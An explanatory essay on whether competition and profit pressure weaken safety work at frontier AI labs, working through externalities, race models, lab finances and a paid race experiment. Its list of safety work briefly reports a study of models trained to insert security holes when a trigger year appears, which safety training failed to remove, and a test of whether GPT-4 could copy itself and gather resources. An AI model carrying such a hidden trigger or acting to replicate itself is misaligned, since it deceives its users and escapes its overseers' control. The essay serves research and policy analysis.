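# Do commercial incentives undermine safety work at AI labs, and how should labs be judged for it?

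## What is safety work at an AI lab, and what would it mean for profit to undermine it?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop AI models at or near the highest level of ability. They also do much of the work meant to keep those models from hurting people. They test the models, build safeguards, protect them from theft and decide when to release them, all while competing with one another for customers, money and technical leads. Critics argue that this competition weakens the safety work. Defenders reply that customers want products they can trust, and that a careful lab at the frontier can raise its rivals' standards.

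In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued that competition could lead AI companies to spend less on safety than the companies themselves would like. They were analyzing pessimistic scenarios, in which getting to market first brings at least a moderate advantage, rather than making a forecast.

### How a frontier lab earns and spends

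Labs mostly sell access to their models. Individuals pay a monthly subscription for a chatbot, while businesses usually pay per token, a short chunk of text that is often a word or part of one. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from businesses paying by use, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The S-1 is the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public.

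According to the same filing, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in those six months on serving its customers and about four times as much, $9.7 billion, on computing and infrastructure for research and development of future models. Kahn gives the research figure as a single sum, so we can't tell from it how much of the computing went to safety.

Safety work competes with a lab's other work for chips, staff and time. A chip running a safety experiment can't train the next model or serve paying customers at the same time. Engineers who know how to train a large model are often the people best able to find faults in one. Once a model is finished, each extra week of testing delays its sales by a week. Askell and colleagues add that a safer product may perform worse (their example is a speed limit on self-driving cars), and that a lab may have to turn down a lucrative product altogether. Their argument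 applies even if safety work helps a lab make progress, as long as the same money would speed up progress more if spent elsewhere.

### The kinds of safety work

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the dangers of AI by cause. Misuse means that people deliberately use an AI system to do harm, for example by writing malware. Misalignment means that the system pursues something its makers didn't intend. Systemic risks, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power, come from the way AI spreads through society, and can arise even if no single system misbehaves. Labs' safety work deals mainly with misuse and misalignment, and it comes in roughly six kinds.

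- Making products behave well. In 2022 OpenAI hired people to rank a model's answers and then trained the model towards the answers they preferred. The raters ended up liking a small model trained this way better than an untreated one more than a hundred times its size.
- Testing for dangerous abilities. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI let an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, check whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The testers found it ineffective at this.
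- Safeguards against misuse. In early 2025 Anthropic described filters that read what goes into and comes out of a model and block help with, for example, chemical weapons. The first version added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model.
- Security. In 2025 Anthropic limited how fast data could leave the machines that hold its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief would then need longer to copy them, and staff would have more time to notice.
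- Long-term alignment research. In January 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to slip in security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the habit.
- Decisions to delay or withhold a model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but held back the full version over fears of misuse, and published it that November.

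Commercial motives don't affect all of these equally. Training a model to give better answers improves the product, so a lab would do a good deal of it even if it had no concern for safety. The misuse filters use computing power on every request, and most customers would never notice if they disappeared. The 2024 experiment produced nothing to sell. A lab could therefore increase its total spending on "safety" while cutting the parts that customers can't see, and a single budget figure wouldn't show the change.

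### Harm to outsiders, and findings that anyone can use

Externalities give economists a general reason to expect companies to do too little of some kinds of safety work. An externality is a cost that falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger the driver, who chose the car and can sue or buy another brand next time. They also endanger pedestrians, who had no part in the sale.

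Suppose a safety test costs a lab $10 million and prevents, on average, $60 million of harm. If the lab would bear all of that harm, it runs the test. But if only a tenth of the harm would come back to the lab, through lawsuits and lost customers, the test saves the lab just $6 million, and a lab that considers only profit skips it. Society as a whole, including the lab, is then $50 million worse off on average. More generally, if a test costs *c* and prevents expected harm *H*, of which the lab would bear a share *s*, a lab that considers only profit will skip a test that would benefit society whenever *c* is between *sH* and *H*.

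An AI lab may bear only a small share of the harm its products cause. For example, a biased tool for deciding who gets bail harms defendants, but courts buy it. A company also can't pay out more than it has. Askell and colleagues point out that if this caps its losses from a very large disaster, the company may give the worst outcomes too little weight. Insurance might not cover the rest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported Anthropic's warning to investors that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

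In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026), dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that the filing covers catastrophes, job losses and rogue agents only as possible harms to Anthropic. He wants the company to publish a second document on the harms to everyone else. His commentary is a fair illustration of an externality but weak evidence about Anthropic's conduct, because such filings exist to tell investors what could go wrong for them. Some of his examples, such as a fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people in the Netherlands, also don't involve frontier labs.

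Safety research has the opposite problem, because it produces benefits that the lab can't collect. A published safety finding is a good example of a public good, which is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to keep people from using. If one lab works out how to detect a hidden habit like the one in the 2024 experiment and publishes the method, every other lab can apply it the next day. Suppose the research costs $20 million and the result is worth $8 million to each of five labs. Together they gain $40 million, so the research is worth doing. But no lab gains enough to pay for it alone, and each would do best if another lab paid.

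A lab can keep a safety finding to itself. That may protect its advantage over other labs, but their models then go without the fix, and the public is exposed to those models too. Research on making models more capable has a simpler reward, because a lab can keep the method private and sell the result.

Labs may still do safety work despite this. Askell and colleagues assume that companies seek only profit so that they can study a kind of worst case, and they say they don't find the assumption plausible. People who work at labs care what their products do. Labs also have ordinary business reasons to prevent harm to their customers or themselves, because those harms aren't externalities.

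### Rivals, investors and customers

"Commercial pressure" covers several things that can push in different directions. One way to separate them is to imagine each one without the others.

A lab that delays a release by a month to finish testing may permanently lose some sales to a close rival, whereas a lab without competitors would make most of those sales a month later. The market has been changing quickly enough for this to matter. OpenAI's quarterly revenue fell below Anthropic's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, then grew by almost 50% to $10 billion in the third, helped by new models and aggressive price cuts, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic reported $16.96 billion for the third quarter, though the two companies count sales through partners differently.

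Rivals matter most directly to pacing, which means deliberately slowing work on more capable models so that safety work can catch up. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down alone and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. On his reading, which is a summary and not Anthropic's wording, the company sees slowing down by itself as a way to lose.

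Investors would still want a return if there were only one lab, and they have invested heavily in the expectation of growth. CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. By Dina's account, OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. It was also seeking new money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). A company with losses that large has to keep persuading people to fund it.

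Long contracts for computing increase the pressure to grow. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of the $630 billion in deals it has signed. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," the company told investors. But Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments even before it listed. As a public benefit corporation, it also has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and a stated public purpose (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The figures show that Anthropic needs to grow, but not that it has cut any safety work to do so.

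Customers can strengthen or weaken a lab's incentive to do safety work. A bank that fears an embarrassing error will pay for a reliable model. But buyers find it hard to judge, and therefore to reward, the safety of a complex system. They can easily compare price, speed and ability, and Kahn notes that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

A large customer can also object to a safeguard directly. Anthropic refused to give the US government permission to use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump announced that he had ordered every federal agency to drop Anthropic's technology. The Department of War also designated Anthropic a national security risk, and by October the courts had split over whether it could, Nolan reports. The refusal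 became costly without a rival or shareholder having to be involved, although the government could presumably drop Anthropic more easily because there were other suppliers.

### Less safety than what?

The claim that profit undermines safety work means that there is less safety work than there otherwise would be, or less than there should be. People who argue about this often have different baselines in mind, and evidence that would settle the question for one baseline may be useless for another. There are three baselines to distinguish.

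The no-rivals baseline is the safety work a lab would choose to do if it had no competitors. Askell and colleagues use this baseline when they predict that racing lowers investment in safety. Nobody can observe it directly, because every frontier lab has rivals. The evidence has to come from mathematical models of races, experiments, and cases where a lab changed its plans after a competitor acted.

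The social baseline is the amount of safety work that society would choose if it counted everyone's costs and benefits. In the workable version that Askell and colleagues offer, risks should be at levels most people would tolerate, and the evidence for the risk estimates should also be acceptable. A lab can fall below the baseline even without rivals, because outsiders bear the harm. It can also fall below it by believing its model is safer than it is. The gap is difficult to measure because doing so requires estimating how likely and how bad some very rare events are.

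The promise baseline is what the lab said it would do, for instance in a safety framework, its published policy on which dangers it tests for and how it will respond. This baseline is by far the easiest to check, because anyone can compare the lab's conduct with the document. But it depends entirely on what the lab chose to promise, so a lab that commits to very little will rarely fall short.

A hypothetical lab, Larkfield, has promised six weeks of safety testing before each release. Without pressure from rivals it would test for ten weeks, and a well-informed public would want eight. Then a rival announces a launch date, and Larkfield releases after six weeks of testing. It has kept its promise, but it has tested for four weeks less than it would have without the rival and two weeks less than a well-informed public would want.

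Suppose Larkfield had tested for eight weeks instead. Competition would still have shortened testing by two weeks, but the public would have had no reason to complain. Askell and colleagues observe that price wars also push companies into outcomes they would rather avoid, and customers are mostly better off. Falling short of the no-rivals baseline is bad for the public only if the lab also falls below the social baseline.

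The number of weeks spent testing is a crude measure, since eight weeks of poor tests may find less than three weeks of good ones. The reason for a shortfall also matters. If Larkfield had stopped at six weeks because its staff thought they had found everything, the public would be just as exposed, but profit would not be the reason. Commercial pressure is to blame only if there is some sign that a rival, an investor or a customer changed the decision.

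## Why would competition make a lab spend less on safety?

To study how rivals affect safety, researchers have built race models, mathematical models in which developers choose between speed and safety and the first to finish wins a prize. These models can show which assumptions are enough to make developers less careful and which features of a race make the problem worse, but they can't show how OpenAI or Anthropic actually behaves.

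Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that industry insiders also worry that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that later work still builds on. Several teams, each with a certain ability, *c*, compete to build the first powerful AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to companies and treats ability as how fast a firm could go with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions.

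Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works. A team that chooses a safety level of 0.7 lowers its score by 0.7 and still runs a 30% risk of disaster if it wins.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it minds a rival winning. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

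In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) draws on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose to describe the rivalry between Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Cowen says each sincerely believes that the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI. If he is right, enmity between the labs is high for reasons that would remain even if nobody stood to make money.

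Now suppose there are two teams, both know each other's ability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the rival must choose a safety level below *s* − *D* to make up the gap and overtake. Its AI would then succeed with a probability just under *s* − *D*, and since success is worth 1, that is also its expected payoff.

The rival's alternative is to let the leader win. The leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, which gives the rival 1 − *e*, and otherwise everyone gets 0. The rival's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). So it overtakes only if

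*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*),

which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of at most *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is 1 or more. It has no reason to go lower, because that would add risk to a race it is already winning. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of *D* = 0.2 and the highest enmity, *e* = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2/1 = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader tried to stay at 0.5, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.3. That would be reckless, but a nearly 30% chance of success is better than the payoff of 0 it gets from losing. The leader then has to cut its precautions to get back in front, the rival cuts again, and this continues until the leader reaches 0.2. At that point, the rival could only draw level by dropping every precaution.

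With the same lead but *e* = 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. Overtaking would still give the rival just under 0.3, but it now gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from letting the leader win, so it does not overtake. The race is safer only because the rival minds losing less, as the teams' abilities and the speed they lose to precautions have not changed.

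If the two teams are exactly level, *D* is 0, and the leader's safety level is 0 for any enmity above zero. This result is uncomfortable for Cowen, who would like all the big labs, including Meta and Google, to roughly tie for first place. The model covers only the danger of an accident, not what a lone winner might do with its power, so it doesn't refute him. But someone who wants a competitive market should take into account that a close race can reduce safety.

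The model is also built on pessimistic assumptions. In it, each precaution slows a team down and never helps it win, and a single choice determines both who wins and how great the risk is. Real labs choose repeatedly, and some of their safety work improves the product.

### More rivals, and better-informed rivals

Armstrong and colleagues also analyze races with any number of teams, *n*, and different amounts of information. They assume that each team's ability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is large, ability mostly decides the race, so a team gains relatively little by dropping precautions.

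In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level, *s*, by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally safe rival. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in that case its AI is now less likely to work, which is an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety.

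More teams lower this number because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own lack of care. When everyone knows everyone's ability, having more teams instead tends to make *D* smaller, because the second-best team is likely to be closer behind the best one.

The table uses their formulas to calculate the chance of disaster when abilities range from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1.

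| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

Teams are more likely to cut precautions when they know how they compare with their rivals. A team that doesn't know has to allow for the possibility that it is well ahead, in which case cutting precautions would add risk for no benefit. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning safely, so it has little to lose by taking risks. When two strong teams know they are nearly level, both can see that a small cut in precautions could decide the race.

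Both results have exceptions. If teams know only their own ability and ability matters a lot, extra teams make the race safer. Only weak teams take risks with safety then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. For example, with enmity of 0.5 and abilities of up to 6, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%. If enmity is low and ability matters little, making every team's ability public can also be safer than having each team know only its own, though the race is still safest when no team knows any team's ability, including its own.

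Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) later modelled countries racing to build a dangerous military technology in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. They found that revealing rivals' capabilities can reduce risk if countries learn that they are far apart, but increase it if they learn that they are close. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory.

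Frontier labs can try one another's released models, so their situation is closer to the bottom row of the table than the top. They know much less about what their rivals have built but not yet released.

### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each additional team brings its own abilities to the race. Splitting an industry among more firms can instead leave the total number of chips and engineers unchanged. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study this case in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows them down.

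Dividing the same pool of resources among more firms moves some of it from safety to speed. AGI is then more likely to end in catastrophe if someone builds it. Suppose an industry has 1,000 engineers. A single firm that employed all of them could put 400 on safety without worrying that someone else would get there first. If ten firms had 100 engineers each, every one of them might decide that it could spare only 15, leaving 150 on safety across the whole industry. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

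In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical market size. With more firms, the risk is so high that the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. In an explanation published by UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, Wioletta Dziuda says that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

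Another made-up example shows how this can be rational. Two firms are racing, and there is a 20% chance that the race causes a catastrophe in which every firm would lose 200, including firms that stayed out. If a third firm joins, the risk rises to 25%. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 60.

Suppose three firms can race for a prize worth 60, and a catastrophe would lose each of them 200, whether or not it raced. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if two firms race and 25% if all three do. With all three racing, even a firm that was certain to win the prize if there was no catastrophe would expect to lose 5 (0.75 × 60 − 0.25 × 200 = −5). But if two firms are already racing, the third expects to lose 40 by staying out (0.2 × 200) and only 35 by joining, because its one-in-three chance of the prize is worth 15 and its expected loss from catastrophe is 50. So it joins, and all three firms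 are worse off than if nobody had raced.

Most of the danger in this example exists whatever the third firm decides, so it doesn't affect the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a more extreme version, in which the catastrophe term appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. Making the catastrophe worse does nothing to slow the race. This only holds if each firm has little effect on the total risk. A firm that could prevent most of the danger by holding back would have a strong selfish reason to do so.

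Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offer their result as an explanation of why some AI executives warn loudly about the technology while spending billions to build it. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, since a limit on every firm eases some of the pressure on each to keep up. Simpler explanations also fit the behavior. An executive might exaggerate the danger to make the product sound impressive, or believe, as in Cowen's account, that the world is better off if the right company wins.

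In their model, slowing the race by restricting computing power may not make AGI safer. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical market size. With only a few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety.

More firms don't always mean more danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. Breaking up or merging labs could therefore help or hurt, depending on which model is closer to the truth. In both models, though, a race is more dangerous than no race.

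### How much of the hurry comes from the contest?

Labs might go too fast because each lab wants to win and because each ignores the danger it creates for others. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to measure these two reasons separately in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, which makes models more able. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest is used to serve customers. If a lab slows its capability research, safety researchers have more time to learn before each new level of ability arrives. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain.

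Labs compete for a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning it but doesn't guarantee a win. A lab that arrives a year before two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three arrive together. Labs also have a second reason to hurry, the hazard externality. A lab that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving sooner but counts only a third of the danger its speed adds.

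Gan compares how much each month of delay has to reduce the danger before labs will accept it. Suppose a common rule, a limit that binds every lab at once, sets one pace for the industry. The prize goes to one of the labs at any pace, so the only cost of waiting is that profits come later. Gan puts this cost, *r*, at 0.25% a month. A lab that chooses for itself will wait only if the month reduces the danger by at least

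*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of labs, π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake, and κ measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds. With three labs, this comes to about 8.3% a month. The loss from waiting accounts for 0.25 percentage points, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. A racing lab therefore demands 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as the labs would if they decided together.

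| | Computing used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A common rule would cut the risk by 69 percentage points, and removing the contest alone would cut it by 63, or 91% of that reduction. The contest's share depends on which change comes first. If each lab first has to count all the danger it creates but still competes for the prize, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only the last 27 points, or 39%. The average of the two shares is 65%. They differ so much because competing for the prize and ignoring part of the danger multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts only a third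 of the danger gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize.

The top row of the table is mostly assumed. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The same example assumes that government limits on each lab's risk would lower the chance of catastrophe to 40%, and Gan uses that figure to work out how productive safety research is. He also assumes the 5% safety share, the monthly loss from waiting, the size of the prize, and a doubling of computing power every six months. He assumes that racing labs put half their computing into capability research, and sets κ to the value that makes them choose that share.

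The model therefore shows only that if labs raced this hard, and if the danger were this great, impatience and the hazard externality wouldn't be enough to explain it. It can't show that labs will race this hard. Gan attributes the remainder to the contest because nothing else in the model could account for it.

The answer also changes with the level of danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains 44% of the gap on average, and the hazard externality explains more than half. Below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs choose to spend half their computing on capability research, because waiting reduces the danger so little that they would spend more than half even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%, although those surveys weren't specifically about a full-speed takeoff. Someone who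 accepts the lower figures should put much less weight on the headline result.

The common rule also differs from what society would choose, because it maximizes only the labs' joint payoff. It leaves out customers' gains from better AI, which are a reason to go faster than the 69-month pace, and everyone else's losses in a catastrophe, which are a reason to go slower.

Since the safety share never changes, the model examines how fast labs move, not whether they cut their safety budgets. When Gan raises the share to 25% at every lab, the risk falls from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further if the labs kept their pace, but they respond by putting 75% of their computing into capability research. For the same reason, he expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that six companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race.

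Adding labs also raises the risk in Gan's model, even though each lab has its own computing power rather than a share of a fixed pool. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs racing and 81% with four.

His most surprising suggestion is that labs would slow down if they all published their capability research immediately. None could get ahead, and each lab's work would move all of them forward, so both reasons for haste would disappear and the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, because a lab that knows a rival is close behind will hurry, but it has no reason to if the two share everything. But real labs publish late and keep a lot private, and foreign competitors can read what they publish.

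### What one careful lab can achieve

Gan finds that a lab that slowed down alone would reduce the risk, but by much less than a limit on every lab would. In this scenario, one of the three labs cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule while the other two remain free to choose. Those two reduce their capability research from 50% of their computing to 35%, because they have less to gain from extra speed once one competitor has dropped back. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to everyone.

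| Careful lab's capability research | Rivals' capability research | Chance of catastrophe | If all three labs did the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

An 18-point fall in the chance of catastrophe would be enormous, so one lab's restraint is useful in this model. But in the first row, Gan's formulas imply that the careful lab finishes about four years after its rivals, and that its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to around 1%. A company that depended on investors might not survive the delay, although the model doesn't include investors.

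If all three labs promised to go slowly but nothing enforced the promise, each lab would gain by breaking it.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint by a single firm. In their model, a firm that convincingly commits to more safety and less speed should lead its competitors to slow down too, and they can all end up better off. Rivals also slow down in Gan's model if the restraint is large. But if it is small, they slow down only when the prize is large enough compared with what labs keep even if they lose, and speed up when it is smaller. The numbers Gan assumes fall exactly on the boundary between these cases, where a small step by one lab has no effect on the others. Nobody has measured the prize well enough to say which case applies to the real industry.

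In other models, firms hold back for their own reasons. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms race forever if the risk is low enough but can cooperate on a slower pace under other conditions. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) finds that a firm may delay to learn from its rivals' experiments.

### An experiment with paid volunteers

All these models assume that developers calculate and make their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analyzed the choices of 338 people who played such a race for money. They recruited the players through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay.

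The volunteers played in pairs, each as a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round they chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

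Choosing Unsafe carried a risk only for the winner, who could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The risk grew with the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, recording them before collecting the data. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. Both predictions failed. After the first round, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk. In the 10% version, which the researchers added later, players chose it 64% of the time.

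In the 90% version, people chose Unsafe more than half the time, which is surprisingly often given the payoffs. Two players who always chose Safe would expect to earn 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 7. An occasional Unsafe move can still make sense, because a single one against a rival who always plays Safe is enough to win the whole prize at a small risk.

When the researchers then searched the data for other patterns, the clearest was that players responded to each other. After accounting for the player's own last move and position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe as after the rival had chosen Safe. This resembles the way people reciprocate in many experiments on cooperation, and the way each team in Armstrong and colleagues' model cuts its precautions in response to the other's cuts.

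The evidence about falling behind is weaker, even though it gave the paper its title. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern tended to go the other way. In the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, the effects of the rival's last move and the player's position both fell just short of significance.

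Searching for patterns after the main predictions have failed makes it easier to find one by chance, so both results need a new experiment to confirm them. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against reading the results as cause and effect. The two players in a pair had been reacting to each other since the start of the game, so one round's choice is hard to separate from the earlier rounds.

The experiment gives some reason to expect labs to react to one another's safety decisions, but no way to estimate how strongly. The people who run companies may well be as prone to copying a rival's risky move as the paid volunteers were. But the volunteers, 44% of whom were from South Africa, were taking part in a 20-minute study for a few pounds, with at most two minutes for each decision. A lab has months to decide, and it has lawyers, a reputation, and employees who may object or resign. It also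 has billions of dollars at stake, which could make it either more careful or more desperate.

The game also left out the most worrying feature of AI races, which is that a disaster could hurt rivals and the public as well as the lab responsible. In the game, a setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk. People might be more careful if they could harm others, or less careful if others shared the harm. Every volunteer also had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made anyone act less safely. Testing that would require other volunteers to play the same game alone.

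## When does self-interest keep a lab careful?

Self-interest gives labs limited reasons to be careful. A bad enough AI disaster could end profits for every lab, and a lab can also lose customers if its products harm them.

### When a disaster would ruin both firms

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its technology, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change its speed at any time. A safety threshold, the level of technology that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits.

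A firm's profit grows at rate α when the firm develops at full speed, and shrinks at a smaller rate β when its rival does. The firms can race, with both going at full speed, or pace, with both advancing exactly as fast as the safety threshold.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that α is 60% a year, β is 40%, and the threshold rises at half of full speed. If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains an extra 0.5 × (60 − 40) = 10 percentage points of growth a year. When the risk of disaster from racing is below 10% a year, the extra growth outweighs the danger for them, so pacing can't last.

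But a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up 0.5 × 60 = 30 points of growth, so slowing alone benefits it only if the risk is above 30% a year. Above that level, a leading firm would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did, so the race would not be permanent.

Between 10% and 30%, either outcome can last. Both firms would prefer to pace, but each should do so only if it expects the other to. With a constant risk above the threshold, the general formulas for the two cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α.

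In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this middle range, a firm with a small lead slows down and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the first firm ends up with 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had never slowed down. The loss is only 1.5%, but a firm that expects its rival to race has no selfish reason to accept it.

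This is more hopeful than Gan's model, in which each lab would gain by breaking a promise to go slowly. The labs in that model choose only once, whereas these firms can watch each other and punish a broken promise by racing.

However, self-interest helps only when the danger is very high. The firms count only their own lost profits, so with the numbers above they would race at a risk of 5% a year, which the public might find appalling. The leader also races on if the technology is already far above the safety threshold, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. With many firms instead of two, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, one firm's pause may barely change the danger.

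Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because firms then give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If the threshold rose at 80% of full speed, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 4% and 12%. But the threshold rises by itself in this model, so we can't use it to determine whether profit would lead a firm to pay for the research.

### What rivals can't see

Labs use new models internally before they release them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also covers this case by assuming that a rival sees a firm's progress only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly starts racing can use the delay to build a lead that its rival can never close, since neither can go faster than full speed. A longer delay allows a larger lead, which makes racing in secret more tempting.

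The table applies the paper's formulas to the same made-up numbers. It also assumes that the firms discount future profits by 25% a year.

| Yearly risk while racing | What can last if progress is visible | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Only racing | None |
| 12% | Racing or pacing | 8 months |
| 20% | Racing or pacing | 3 years 8 months |
| 35% | Only pacing | Any delay |

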